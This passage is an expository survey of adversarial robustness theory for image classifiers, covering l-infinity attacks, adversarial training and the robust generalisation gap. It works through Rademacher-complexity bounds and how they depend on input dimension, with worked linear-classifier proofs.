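# Generalisation bounds for adversarial risk in deep networks, and the problem of input dimension under l-infinity attacks

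## Adversarial risk and the robust generalisation gap

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels as input, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Deep neural networks classify ordinary photographs accurately, but a change too small for a person to notice often makes them mislabel a photograph with high confidence. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

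Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, trains the network on altered pictures. It usually works better on the training pictures than on new ones, and this difference is the robust generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory, which relates error on a sample to error on the population it was drawn from, provides upper bounds on the gap. Many of these bounds grow with the number of pixels when the attacker may change every pixel a little. Since 2018, theorists have studied whether the gap itself grows in this way or the growth is an artefact of the proofs.

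### Perturbations and margins

Each input has d coordinates. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A perturbation is a list of d numbers that an attacker adds to an image x to produce an altered image x′. In the theory, the attacker can use only perturbations of size at most ε, the attack radius, and the result depends heavily on how one measures size.

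An l2 attack limits the sum of the squared changes to ε², so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. An l-infinity attack can change every coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others. At equal ε, the l-infinity set is therefore much larger, and its corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from the original image, where d is the number of coordinates. *S2O* (Jin, Yi et al., 2026) uses the customary radii for pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which are 8/255 for l-infinity and 128/255 for l2. On CIFAR-10, a corner of this l-infinity set is about 1.74 away from the image, more than three times the l2 radius.

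A toy classifier illustrates the difference. It sorts grey images of four pixels, two on top and two on the bottom, into two classes, "bright top" and "bright bottom". The score of each class is the sum of its two pixels. An image with top pixels 0.7 and 0.6 and bottom pixels 0.6 and 0.4 scores 1.3 for "bright top" and 1.0 for "bright bottom", so the classifier is right if the true label is "bright top". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 0.3.

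Now let ε = 0.1. An l-infinity attacker darkens both top pixels by 0.1 and brightens both bottom pixels by 0.1, so the scores become 1.1 and 1.2 and the classifier errs. An l2 attacker with the same radius does best by changing each pixel by 0.05, which leaves scores of 1.2 and 1.1 and a correct answer. The adversarial margin, which is the smallest margin the attacker can force, is therefore −0.1 under the l-infinity attack and +0.1 under the l2 attack. The l-infinity attack reduces the margin by ε for each of the four pixels, a total of ε times the l1 norm of the weights (the dual norm of l-infinity). With more pixels of the same weight, this reduction would grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

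For a general classifier f with scores f_j, the adversarial margin on an example (x, y) is

$$\rho_\varepsilon(f;x,y)=\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(x')\Big).$$

Adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier err on a fresh example. Its empirical version, the adversarial training error, is the corresponding fraction of the m training examples:

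$$\tilde R(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\rho_\varepsilon(f;x,y)\le 0\big],\qquad \tilde R_m(f)=\frac1m\,\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le 0\}.$$

The robust generalisation gap is the adversarial risk minus the adversarial training error, with ties counted as errors in both. If a toy classifier has three training images with margins 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the l-infinity attack can overcome only the smallest margin, its ordinary training error is zero and its adversarial training error is one third. Experimental papers mostly report adversarial or "robust" accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial error, so the gap is then robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy.

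### Adversarial training and its approximate attack

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ of a network to lower the average loss, a smooth stand-in for the error count. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause around each training example:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

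For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly at reasonable cost. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, give the update

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big).$$

The attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit. In the toy classifier, the useful direction for each pixel never changes, so one step of size 0.1 reaches the worst corner. In a deep network, the direction changes as the image changes, so the attack has to repeat the step. A common setting, used by Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive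 Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, is ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. This allows a pixel to reach the limit and still have steps left to reverse direction.

A perturbation that fools the network proves that the example is vulnerable, but if PGD finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The error under PGD is therefore at most the true adversarial error, and often well below it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD trajectories, the average loss climbs over the early steps and then levels off. This may happen because PGD has found the worst perturbation, or equally because it is stuck at a local maximum.

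Adding steps does not help much with this. Going from ten to fifty steps of PGD lowers the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' best network on CIFAR-10 test images only from 61.87% to 61.11%, but AutoAttack, an ensemble of four different attacks, lowers it to 54.56%. Even the error found by AutoAttack is only a lower bound on the true adversarial error.

### The gap in experiments

A large gap between adversarial accuracy on training and test data prompted the theoretical work. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a ResNet (a common type of deep convolutional network) that, after PGD training, had an adversarial accuracy of about 96% on the CIFAR-10 training set but 47% on the test set. This 49-point gap is far larger than the gap the same kind of network shows on unaltered images.

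Recent figures for the same dataset look much better at first. Jin and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 given plain adversarial training reaches 62.33% accuracy on training images and 52.77% on test images under a twenty-step PGD attack, a gap of 9.56 points. Luo and colleagues find gaps between 2.86 and 10.36 points for eight newer training methods on a wider network.

The gap shrank by about 39 points between the 2018 figure and the one from *S2O*, with about 34 of those points due to lower training accuracy and fewer than six to higher test accuracy. The networks and attacks differ, so this split is rough, but it shows why a small gap doesn't prove robustness. A classifier that fails equally often on training and test images has no gap, however often it fails. PGD also understates the error on both sets, so the measured gap can be too large or too small. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared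 in *VanillaBench* (2026) reach between 27% and 64% test accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

Adversarial test accuracy depends on when training stops. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Its adversarial test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, although the adversarial training error kept falling. This effect, called robust overfitting, was more severe in their experiments at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255. Gaps as large as those reported earlier still occur. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained student networks to imitate the outputs of a robust teacher network under attack. With one highly robust teacher, the final gap averaged 53.2 points over five such distillation methods. With another teacher, which was less certain about hard examples, it averaged 28.1.

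Lee and Chung trace the overfitting to particular training images. They trained sixty ResNet-18 models, using six training procedures with ten random seeds each, and all sixty failed on the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 images. Adding such images to a training set widened the gap. They also prove a version of the effect for a two-layer network. If the training set contains a few examples whose only useful feature the network cannot represent, adversarial training fits those examples through their noise and the adversarial test error ends up near one half or higher, whereas without such examples the error tends to zero.

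The proof requires d to be at least of the order of m². CIFAR-10 falls short of this by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the proof illustrates a mechanism more than it explains the measured gap. By contrast, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that, under suitable relations between signal, noise and ε, a two-layer transformer applied to image patches reaches nearly zero adversarial training loss and still has small adversarial test error. Fitting the training set perfectly therefore does not determine how large the gap will be.

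### What a generalisation bound asserts

A test set measures the gap of one finished network. A generalisation bound is an inequality that one can prove without a test set, and it has the following form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the m training examples, every classifier f in a class F satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\ \le\ \tilde R_m(f)+\text{a term that depends on } F,\ m \text{ and } \delta.$$

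The confidence level is 1 − δ because a training sample can always turn out unrepresentative. Raising it loosens the bound only slightly. For a single classifier fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a term of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.7 percentage points, and lowering δ to 0.000001 raises it only to 1.2. The term shrinks as 1/√m, so four times as much data halves it.

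Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained classifier, because training chooses the classifier using the data. A classifier that memorised the sample, for example, would have zero training error but no predictive value on other data. The standard remedy is to prove the inequality for all members of F at once, so that it holds for whichever one training selects. If F has N members, the term in the bound becomes √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). Compression bounds use this result by replacing the network class with a small finite set.

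Experiments follow the 1/√m rule only loosely. When Luo and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 training set with 50,000 images from a generative model, the gap fell for six of their eight methods and rose for the other two. It fell by the full factor of √2 for only one method. These results do not contradict the theory, because the bound is only an upper limit on the gap and the generated images are not drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes.

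### Rademacher complexity and covers

A neural network class is infinite, so ln N has to give way to some other measure of richness. Rademacher complexity is the usual one. Attach to each training example z_i a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in a class H can line up with the signs:

$$\mathfrak R_S(H)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\Big].$$

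A class with a single function has complexity zero, since random signs cancel on average. At the other extreme, if a class of functions with values 0 and 1 can produce every pattern of values on the sample, then for any choice of signs it contains a function that equals 1 on exactly the examples with positive sign. On average these are half the sample, so the complexity is 1/2.

Let ℓ_F be the class of losses, one function of (x, y) for each classifier in F. The standard theorem, in the form that Yin and colleagues quote and for losses between 0 and 1, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

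$$R(f)\le R_m(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\ell_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where R and R_m are the ordinary risk and its average over the sample. The last term is about 2.2 percentage points at m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, so everything hangs on the middle one. For the class that can produce every pattern, the middle term equals 1, and the theorem then gives no information about an error rate.

The adversarial version costs no extra work. The worst loss within radius ε of x is still a function of (x, y) with values between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to it as it stands:

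$$\tilde R(f)\le \tilde R_m(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The two risks are averages of the worst-case loss, and they agree with the earlier definitions when the loss counts errors. The difficulty now lies in the complexity of the worst-case losses, each of which involves a maximisation over a d-dimensional box. The central technical question is how much larger this complexity is than that of the ordinary losses, and whether it depends on d.

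Yin and colleagues also recall that Rademacher complexity is tight up to constants for the largest gap over the whole class F. The network that training returns may have a much smaller gap, so a lower bound on the complexity is weaker evidence than a lower bound on that network's gap.

For networks one usually applies the theorem to a loss that depends on the margin. Fix a level γ > 0 in advance, and let the loss be 1 when the adversarial margin is at most 0, fall in a straight line, and reach 0 at γ. This loss is never smaller than the error count at margin 0 and never larger than the count at margin γ. Its slope is 1/γ, and a standard contraction lemma lets that factor come out in front of the complexity. The result is

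$$\tilde R(f)\le\frac1m\,\#\{i:\rho_\varepsilon(f;x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}+\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\mathfrak R_S(\rho_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

with ρ_F for the class of adversarial margins. A larger γ shrinks the second term and makes the first one stricter. In the toy example with three images, raising γ from 0 to 0.2 raises the first term from one third to two thirds.

Theorists often bound the Rademacher complexity using covering numbers. The covering number N(r) of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance r of one of them, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference on any training example. Replacing a function by the nearest of these N(r) functions changes its average agreement with the random signs by at most r. The best of N(r) fixed functions with values between 0 and 1 has an expected agreement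 of at most √(2 ln N(r)/m), so the Rademacher complexity is at most r + √(2 ln N(r)/m).

### Vacuous bounds and certificates

A bound on an error rate is vacuous when it is 1 or more, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Simply counting classifiers can give such a bound. If a network has ten million weights and each weight can take only two values, the class is finite and ln N is about 6.9 million. With m = 50,000, the term 2√(2 ln N/m) is then about 33, and it falls below 1 only if ln N is under 6,250. Useful bounds must therefore measure something other than the number of weights, such as their norms or the size of a simpler classifier that behaves the same way on the sample.

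Yin and colleagues note that the classical techniques (VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and algorithmic stability) had all produced vacuous bounds for deep networks even without an attacker, and that bounds normalised by the margin came closer to the behaviour seen in experiments. *PRBench* (2025) lists the same techniques as the main theoretical approaches to robust overfitting. The 2018 ResNet had a robust generalisation gap of about 49 points, so any valid bound for it must be at least that large, and a bound twice that size is close to vacuous. Theorists defend vacuous bounds by arguing that their form shows which quantities matter. This defence is reasonable for comparing two networks but weak for input dimension, because a factor of √d in a bound far above 1 may come from the proof technique alone.

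A generalisation bound also differs from a robustness certificate, which proves that no perturbation within radius ε changes a given network's prediction on a given input. The proof involves no probability and does not cover other inputs. Yin and colleagues describe methods that compute certificates by replacing the attacker's problem with an easier one whose solution is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. They note that analyses of these methods usually provide no guarantee for new data.

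The two kinds of result can be combined. The first term of the adversarial theorem is the true worst-case error on the training set. PGD can only underestimate this error, so substituting the PGD error loses the guarantee. Certificates for the training images can only overestimate it, because an image without a certificate counts as an error, so the inequality remains valid when the first term is computed from certificates.

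## What "dimension-free" means under l-infinity attacks

How far the attacker can move a score determines how the worst-case losses depend on d. For a linear classifier, one can calculate this distance by hand.

### The largest change in a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts its sign. An attacker who adds η to x changes the score by ⟨w, η⟩. No coordinate of η exceeds ε in size, so each term w_kη_k is at most ε|w_k|, and

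$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle w,\eta\rangle=\varepsilon\sum_{k=1}^d|w_k|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by setting η_k to +ε where w_k is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that high dimension alone can make a linear classifier vulnerable. If the weights have average size a, the score changes by εad, which grows in proportion to d although no pixel changes by more than ε. Their example was a logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits (d = 784). With ε = 0.25, this attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

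The dual norm depends on the attack. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, show that if η can have l_r norm at most ε, the largest reduction an attacker can cause in the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is ε‖w‖_{r\*}, where 1/r + 1/r\* = 1 and ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_k|^p)^{1/p} is the l_p norm. The dual norm is therefore l1 for the l-infinity attack and l2 for the l2 attack.

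Two weight vectors with l2 norm 1 can differ greatly in their sensitivity to an l-infinity attack. If the only nonzero weight is a 1 on a single pixel, the l1 norm is 1 and the attack changes the score by ε for any d. If every pixel has weight 1/√d, the l1 norm is d · 1/√d = √d and the attack changes the score by ε√d. With the CIFAR-10 values d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, these changes are 0.031 and 1.74. An l2 attack of radius ε would change both scores by 0.031. Equal weights on all pixels are the worst case, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂ for every w. Equal weights on only k pixels give an l1 norm of √k, which is why sparsity can replace dimension.

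Awasthi and colleagues compute the largest dual norm for any pairing of norms. Among weight vectors with l_p norm at most 1, it is

$$\max\big(1,\;d^{\,1-1/r-1/p}\big).$$

Under an l-infinity attack, the term 1/r is zero, which leaves a factor of √d for weights with a limited l2 norm and 1 for weights with a limited l1 norm. The factor grows with d when the norm that limits the weights doesn't match the norm that limits the attack.

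The same calculation applies to each neuron in the first layer, since a neuron computes a linear score before applying its activation function. An l-infinity attack can change these scores by up to ε times the largest l1 norm among the columns of the weight matrix, called its (1,∞)-norm. In *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019), Balda, Behboodi and colleagues show that a layer multiplies the largest coordinate of a perturbation by at most this norm if the activation function has slope at most 1. Applying this layer by layer limits the change in the final scores to ε times the product of the L layers' norms. For a deep network this is only an upper limit, because the same perturbation may not be the worst for every layer.

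### Converting between l-infinity and l2

The same product, ε√d = √(dε²), is the Euclidean distance from an image to a corner of the l-infinity box around it. This distance is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 · 28 = 8.4 for MNIST with ε = 0.3. The box contains the l2 ball of radius ε and fits inside the l2 ball of radius ε√d.

Replacing ε with ε√d therefore turns a bound for l2 attacks into one for l-infinity attacks. The result is always valid, but for the single-pixel classifier it overstates the effect of the attack by a factor of √d. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, prove a general bound that needs no conversion, because it covers every l_p attack and allows the attack radius to be measured in l-infinity distance. But their examples for linear classifiers and neural networks use the l2 norm to measure distance between inputs, so an l-infinity attack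 of radius ε enters those bounds as a radius of ε√d.

Length alone does little harm, however. A perturbation that adds +ε or −ε to each pixel at random is also ε√d long, but it typically moves the score of the evenly weighted classifier by only about ε, because most of the contributions cancel. The attacker gains the full factor of √d by choosing all d signs to match the weights. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a network trained with such random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% without noise and 17.9% with adversarial training.

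### Four claims in one phrase

"Dimension-free" can mean that a bound has no factor of a power of the input dimension d, that it has no logarithm of d, that it has no norm that can grow with d, or that its assumption about the inputs remains realistic as d grows. A bound can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Dimension dependence is explicit if a power of d appears in the formula, and implicit if d is absent but a norm or sparsity measure can grow with it. Logarithmic dependence is a separate and much milder case.

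For a power of d, take the bound that Tu and colleagues derive for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to have a large margin. If the weights have l2 norm at most Λ and the inputs l2 norm at most r, their bound includes the term

$$\frac{144\,\Lambda\, r\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}.$$

With Λ = r = 1, d = 3,072 and m = 50,000, this term is about 36, far too large to give a useful bound on an error rate. Without the √d it would be 0.64. The √d comes from the covering numbers in the proof rather than from the attack, since the term is the same when the attack radius is zero. Tu and colleagues call the dependence on d "unavoidable" in their bound, but they speculate that a proof using Rademacher complexity might remove it.

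A bound that Awasthi and colleagues give for weights with l1 norm at most W illustrates the logarithm. If no input coordinate exceeds 1 in size, the Rademacher complexity of these linear scores without an attacker is at most

$$W\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{m}},$$

and an l-infinity attack adds at most εW/(2√m), with no d. The logarithm has a simple origin. The weight vector that best matches the random signs can always be one with a single non-zero entry, equal to W or −W. There are 2d such vectors, and the formula for a finite class with N = 2d gives the result. Going from CIFAR-10 to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels multiplies d by 49 and √d by 7, but it raises √(2 ln(2d)) only from 4.2 to 5.0. Theorists often ignore a factor like this. Balda and colleagues describe one of their bounds as dimension-free and add in a footnote "Except for logarithmic terms."

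Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, prove a bound for linear classifiers in which neither d nor its logarithm appears. For inputs with l2 norm at most R and weights with l2 norm at most M₂ and l1 norm at most M₁, the Rademacher complexity under an l-infinity attack is at most

$$\frac{M_2R}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{2\sqrt m}.$$

The bound now depends on d through M₁. With the CIFAR-10 values, the second term is 0.00007 for the single-pixel vector and 0.0039 for the even one, although both have M₂ = 1. Someone who knows only M₂ has to set M₁ = √d M₂, which puts an explicit √d back into the bound. The same objection applies to the sparsity-based bound of Balda and colleagues, because its effective sparsity can range from 1 to d.

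The quantity R in Khim and Loh's first term depends on the size of the inputs. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, an all-white image has l2 norm √d, so R can grow as fast as M₁. The following comparison keeps pixels in this range and fixes the l2 norm of the weights at 1.

| Bound | Power of d | Logarithm of d | Largest weight norm in the bound | Largest input norm in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
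| Tu and colleagues, support vector machines | √d | none | 1 | √d |
| Awasthi and colleagues, l1-limited weights | none | √(2 ln(2d)) | √d | 1 |
| Khim and Loh, linear classifiers | none | none | √d | √d |

None of the three bounds is dimension-free in all four senses. If the l1 norm of the weights stays fixed as d grows, the bound with the logarithm grows only through that logarithm, but Khim and Loh's bound can still grow like √d because R can grow at that rate.

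### How large the inputs are

If the l2 norm of the inputs is held fixed as d grows, an attack with fixed ε becomes stronger relative to the scores. Suppose that every input has l2 norm at most 1. A weight vector of l2 norm 1 then produces scores of magnitude at most 1, but if its entries all have equal magnitude, the attack can change the score by ε√d. For ε = 8/255, this change exceeds 1 once d passes 1,016, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates.

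The same problem affects non-linear classifiers. If an input of l2 norm 1 has 3,072 coordinates of equal magnitude, each magnitude is about 0.018, which is less than ε. The attacker can therefore change every such input to the all-zero input, and no classifier can then distinguish the classes.

Real image attacks do not match this setting. Scaling every CIFAR-10 image to an l2 norm of at most 1 would require dividing each pixel value by √d ≈ 55.4, which would also shrink the usual attack radius from 8/255 to about 0.00057. Keeping the radius at 8/255 after the division would let the attacker change each original pixel by up to 1.74, when the range from black to white is only 1.

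With pixels left between 0 and 1, the comparison comes out very differently. The image has l2 norm at most √d and the perturbation at most ε√d, so

$$\|x+\eta\|_2\le\sqrt d+\varepsilon\sqrt d=(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt d.$$

For CIFAR-10 the limit rises by 3.1%, from 55.4 to 57.2. In Khim and Loh's bound with R = √d and M₂ = 1, the input term is 0.248 and the attack term is at most 0.0039. Both terms grow like √d, and the attack term is never more than ε/2 times the input term. In this setting, nearly all of the growth with dimension therefore comes from the input term, which is present even without an attack.

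The factor 1 + ε describes how much the bound grows, not how much damage an attack does. It measures the perturbation relative to the largest possible input, but whether an attack causes an error depends on the margin, which can be a small fraction of the largest possible score. The logistic regression's error on MNIST rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, where the factor is only 1.25.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made a related objection to the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. They point out that the change εad grows in proportion to d, but so does the score itself if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, so the ratio of the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies d by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine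 at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √d gives about 0.16 in both cases, so the average change per pixel hardly differed.

The experiment is good evidence that extra pixels need not make a classifier more fragile. However, it is a favourable case because interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, and it concerns the strength of an attack on a trained classifier rather than the robust generalisation gap. In the algebra, the score grows in proportion to d only if the weights align systematically with the image. If the weights are random, most contributions to the score cancel, while the attacker's changes all add up because the attacker chooses their signs.

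*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) studies networks of this kind, with inputs scaled to have l2 norm √d so that a typical coordinate has size 1 as d grows. It proves that, for fully connected networks with random weights, an efficient procedure finds adversarial examples with probability tending to 1 as d tends to infinity. A linear calculation suggests why. For such an input and a random weight vector of l2 norm 1, the score typically has size about 1, but the l1 norm of the weights is about 0.8√d. An l-infinity attack of size ε can therefore change the score by about 0.8ε√d, which is about 1.4 at d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255. So the attack can exceed the typical score even when it is small compared with the largest possible score.

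Balda and colleagues assume that no input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value. They present this as an improvement on the work of Yin and colleagues, Khim and Loh, and Tu and colleagues, which they say all assumed inputs with a bounded l2 norm. A theorem under the new assumption still covers every input with an l2 norm of at most 1, since no coordinate of such an input can exceed 1. It also covers ordinary images with pixels between 0 and 1, which usually have an l2 norm above 1.

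"Dimension-free" fits the bounds of Khim and Loh and of Tu and colleagues, who fix an l2 limit on the inputs. It is less accurate for Yin and colleagues, whose bound for networks with one hidden layer contains ‖X‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training sample. For m images with pixels between 0 and 1, this can reach √(md). The bound divides it by m, which leaves √(d/m), so a factor of √d can enter through the data even though the dimension appears explicitly only in a logarithm.

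## Linear classifiers: the exact cost of an l-infinity attack

For two-class linear classifiers, theorists can bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity from above and below, and the two bounds differ only by a small constant factor. Let F contain the linear scores ⟨w, x⟩ whose weights have l_p norm at most W, and let F̃ contain the adversarial margins of the same classifiers. Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that q is infinite for p = 1, equals 2 for p = 2, and equals 1 for p = ∞. Yin and colleagues prove that, for some constant c between 0 and 1 that depends on nothing else,

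$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak R_S(F),\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt m}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\;\le\;\mathfrak R_S(F)+\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The right-hand side limits how much the attack can add to the ordinary complexity. The left-hand side shows that an attack never lowers the complexity, and that no proof can remove the factor d^{1/q} from the complexity of F̃ unless p = 1, where that factor equals 1.

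Awasthi and colleagues later improved the constants. Their upper bound contains only half of the extra term, and their c is 1/(2√2), about 0.354. The upper bound is then at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.4 times the lower bound for any data.

### The proof

The attack can lower a linear score's margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial margin of an example is y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁. The subtracted amount depends on the weights but not on the image, so every training image loses the same amount.

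Write u for the vector Σσ_i y_i x_i and v for the number εΣσ_i, where the σ_i are the random signs. Inserting the adversarial margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)=\frac1m\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{\|w\|_p\le W}\big(\langle w,u\rangle-v\|w\|_1\big)\Big].$$

Without an attack, v is zero and the supremum is W‖u‖_q, because l_q is the dual norm of l_p. With an attack, the best weight for each pixel has the same sign as u_k, so pixel k contributes |w_k|(|u_k| − v). Yin and colleagues therefore write the supremum as W‖u − v sgn(u)‖_q, where sgn(u) is the vector of signs of u. A vector of d signs has l_q norm d^{1/q}, so the triangle inequality limits this expression to

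$$W\|u\|_q+W|v|\,d^{1/q}.$$

The average of |Σσ_i| is at most √m, since random signs mostly cancel. Taking averages and dividing by m yields the upper bound.

The other half of their proof has a gap. The formula W‖u − v sgn(u)‖_q is exact only if v is no larger than any |u_k|. If v exceeds |u_k|, the best weight for pixel k is zero, but the formula still counts v − |u_k| for that pixel. For u = (3, 1), v = 2, W = 1 and p = 2, the best choice puts all the weight on the first pixel and gives 3 − 2 = 1, whereas the formula gives √2. The upper bound still holds with an overestimate, but Yin and colleagues use the formula as an equality in their lower bound.

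The proof by Awasthi and colleagues does not need the formula. Reversing all the random signs turns u into −u and v into −v without changing the average. Replacing w by −w changes the sign of ⟨w, u⟩ but not ‖w‖₁. The following three suprema therefore have the same average:

$$\sup_w\big(\langle w,u\rangle-v\|w\|_1\big),\qquad \sup_w\big(\langle w,u\rangle+v\|w\|_1\big),\qquad \sup_w\big(-\langle w,u\rangle+v\|w\|_1\big).$$

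The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum. Adding the first two expressions therefore cancels the attack terms and gives the ordinary complexity as a lower bound. Adding the last two cancels the image terms and gives the average of sup v‖w‖₁ as another.

When v is negative, the best w in the last supremum is zero. When v is positive, the best w has the largest l1 norm in the class, which is Wd^{1/q}. Only positive values of v contribute, so the average of the supremum is half of Wd^{1/q} times the average of |v|. Khintchine's inequality, which bounds the average size of a randomly signed sum, shows that the average of |Σσ_i| is at least √(m/2). This gives the lower bound with c = 1/(2√2). The upper bound needs only half of the extra term because only positive v contributes there too. For large m, the average of |Σσ_i| is about 0.8√m, so the supremum contributes about 0.4εWd^{1/q}/√m,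 which lies between the lower and upper bounds, whose constants are 0.354 and 0.5.

This extra term does not depend on the images, because it is the Rademacher complexity of a class of constant functions with values between −εWd^{1/q} and 0.

### Three limits on the weights

The factor d^{1/q} is 1 for p = 1, √d for p = 2 and d for p = ∞. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, m = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and W = 1, the attack therefore adds at most 0.00007, 0.0039 and 0.22 to the complexity, respectively. But W = 1 constrains the weights differently in each case. For p = ∞, it allows every pixel to have weight 1, which gives an l1 norm of 3,072.

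A fairer comparison fixes one classifier and uses, for each p, the smallest W that admits it. The three classifiers below all have l2 norm 1, with their weight spread equally over 1, 100 or all 3,072 pixel values. The entries give the most the attack can add to the complexity.

| Norm that limits the weights | 1 weight | 100 equal weights | 3,072 equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 (p = 1) | 0.00007 | 0.0007 | 0.0039 |
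| l2 (p = 2) | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| Largest weight (p = ∞) | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.0039 |

With an l1 limit, the penalty for each classifier depends on its own l1 norm. With the other limits, it depends on the largest l1 norm of any classifier in the class, which can be far higher. The choice of p makes no difference for the classifier with evenly spread weights, because an l1 limit must be at least √d to include it. Limiting the l1 norm therefore helps only if some classifier that relies mainly on a few pixels performs well.

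Adding blank pixels can increase the attack term without changing the ordinary complexity. Suppose we add a black border to every CIFAR-10 image, enlarging it from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels. The new coordinates are zero in every image, so u is zero there and the ordinary complexity stays the same for every p. But the attacker can brighten the border, and d has quadrupled, so the attack term doubles for p = 2, quadruples for p = ∞ and does not change for p = 1.

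This growth does occur for the class as a whole, but it is misleading for a trained classifier. A weight on a pixel that is always black never helps to classify an image, and it reduces the adversarial margin on every image by ε|w_k|. Adversarial training therefore favours setting such a weight to zero. The bound for p = 2 still accounts for these weights because it must hold for every classifier in the class.

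Two independent 2018 papers, one by Khim and Loh and the other by Yin and colleagues, draw different conclusions from almost the same upper bound. Khim and Loh's attack term contains M₁, the limit on the l1 norm, in place of d, and they conclude that attacks have a somewhat limited effect on generalisation. Yin and colleagues limit a single l_p norm, let the l1 norm grow as large as that limit allows, and call the dimension dependence unavoidable. Both conclusions are correct for the class each paper studies. Whether the l1 norm of a good classifier grows with d depends on the data.

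Khim and Loh also calculate what an attack does to the training loss. They use the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin or zero, whichever is larger. On the training set, the attack raises the average hinge loss by at most

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1\times\text{(fraction of training images with adversarial margin below 1)}.$$

In their risk bound, the attack contributes εM₁/√m to the gap. If the classifier's l1 norm equals M₁, the limit on the training loss exceeds this term once the fraction is above 1/√m, which takes only 224 images when m = 50,000. An attack can therefore raise a linear classifier's training loss by much more than it raises the bound on the gap.

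### The ordinary term

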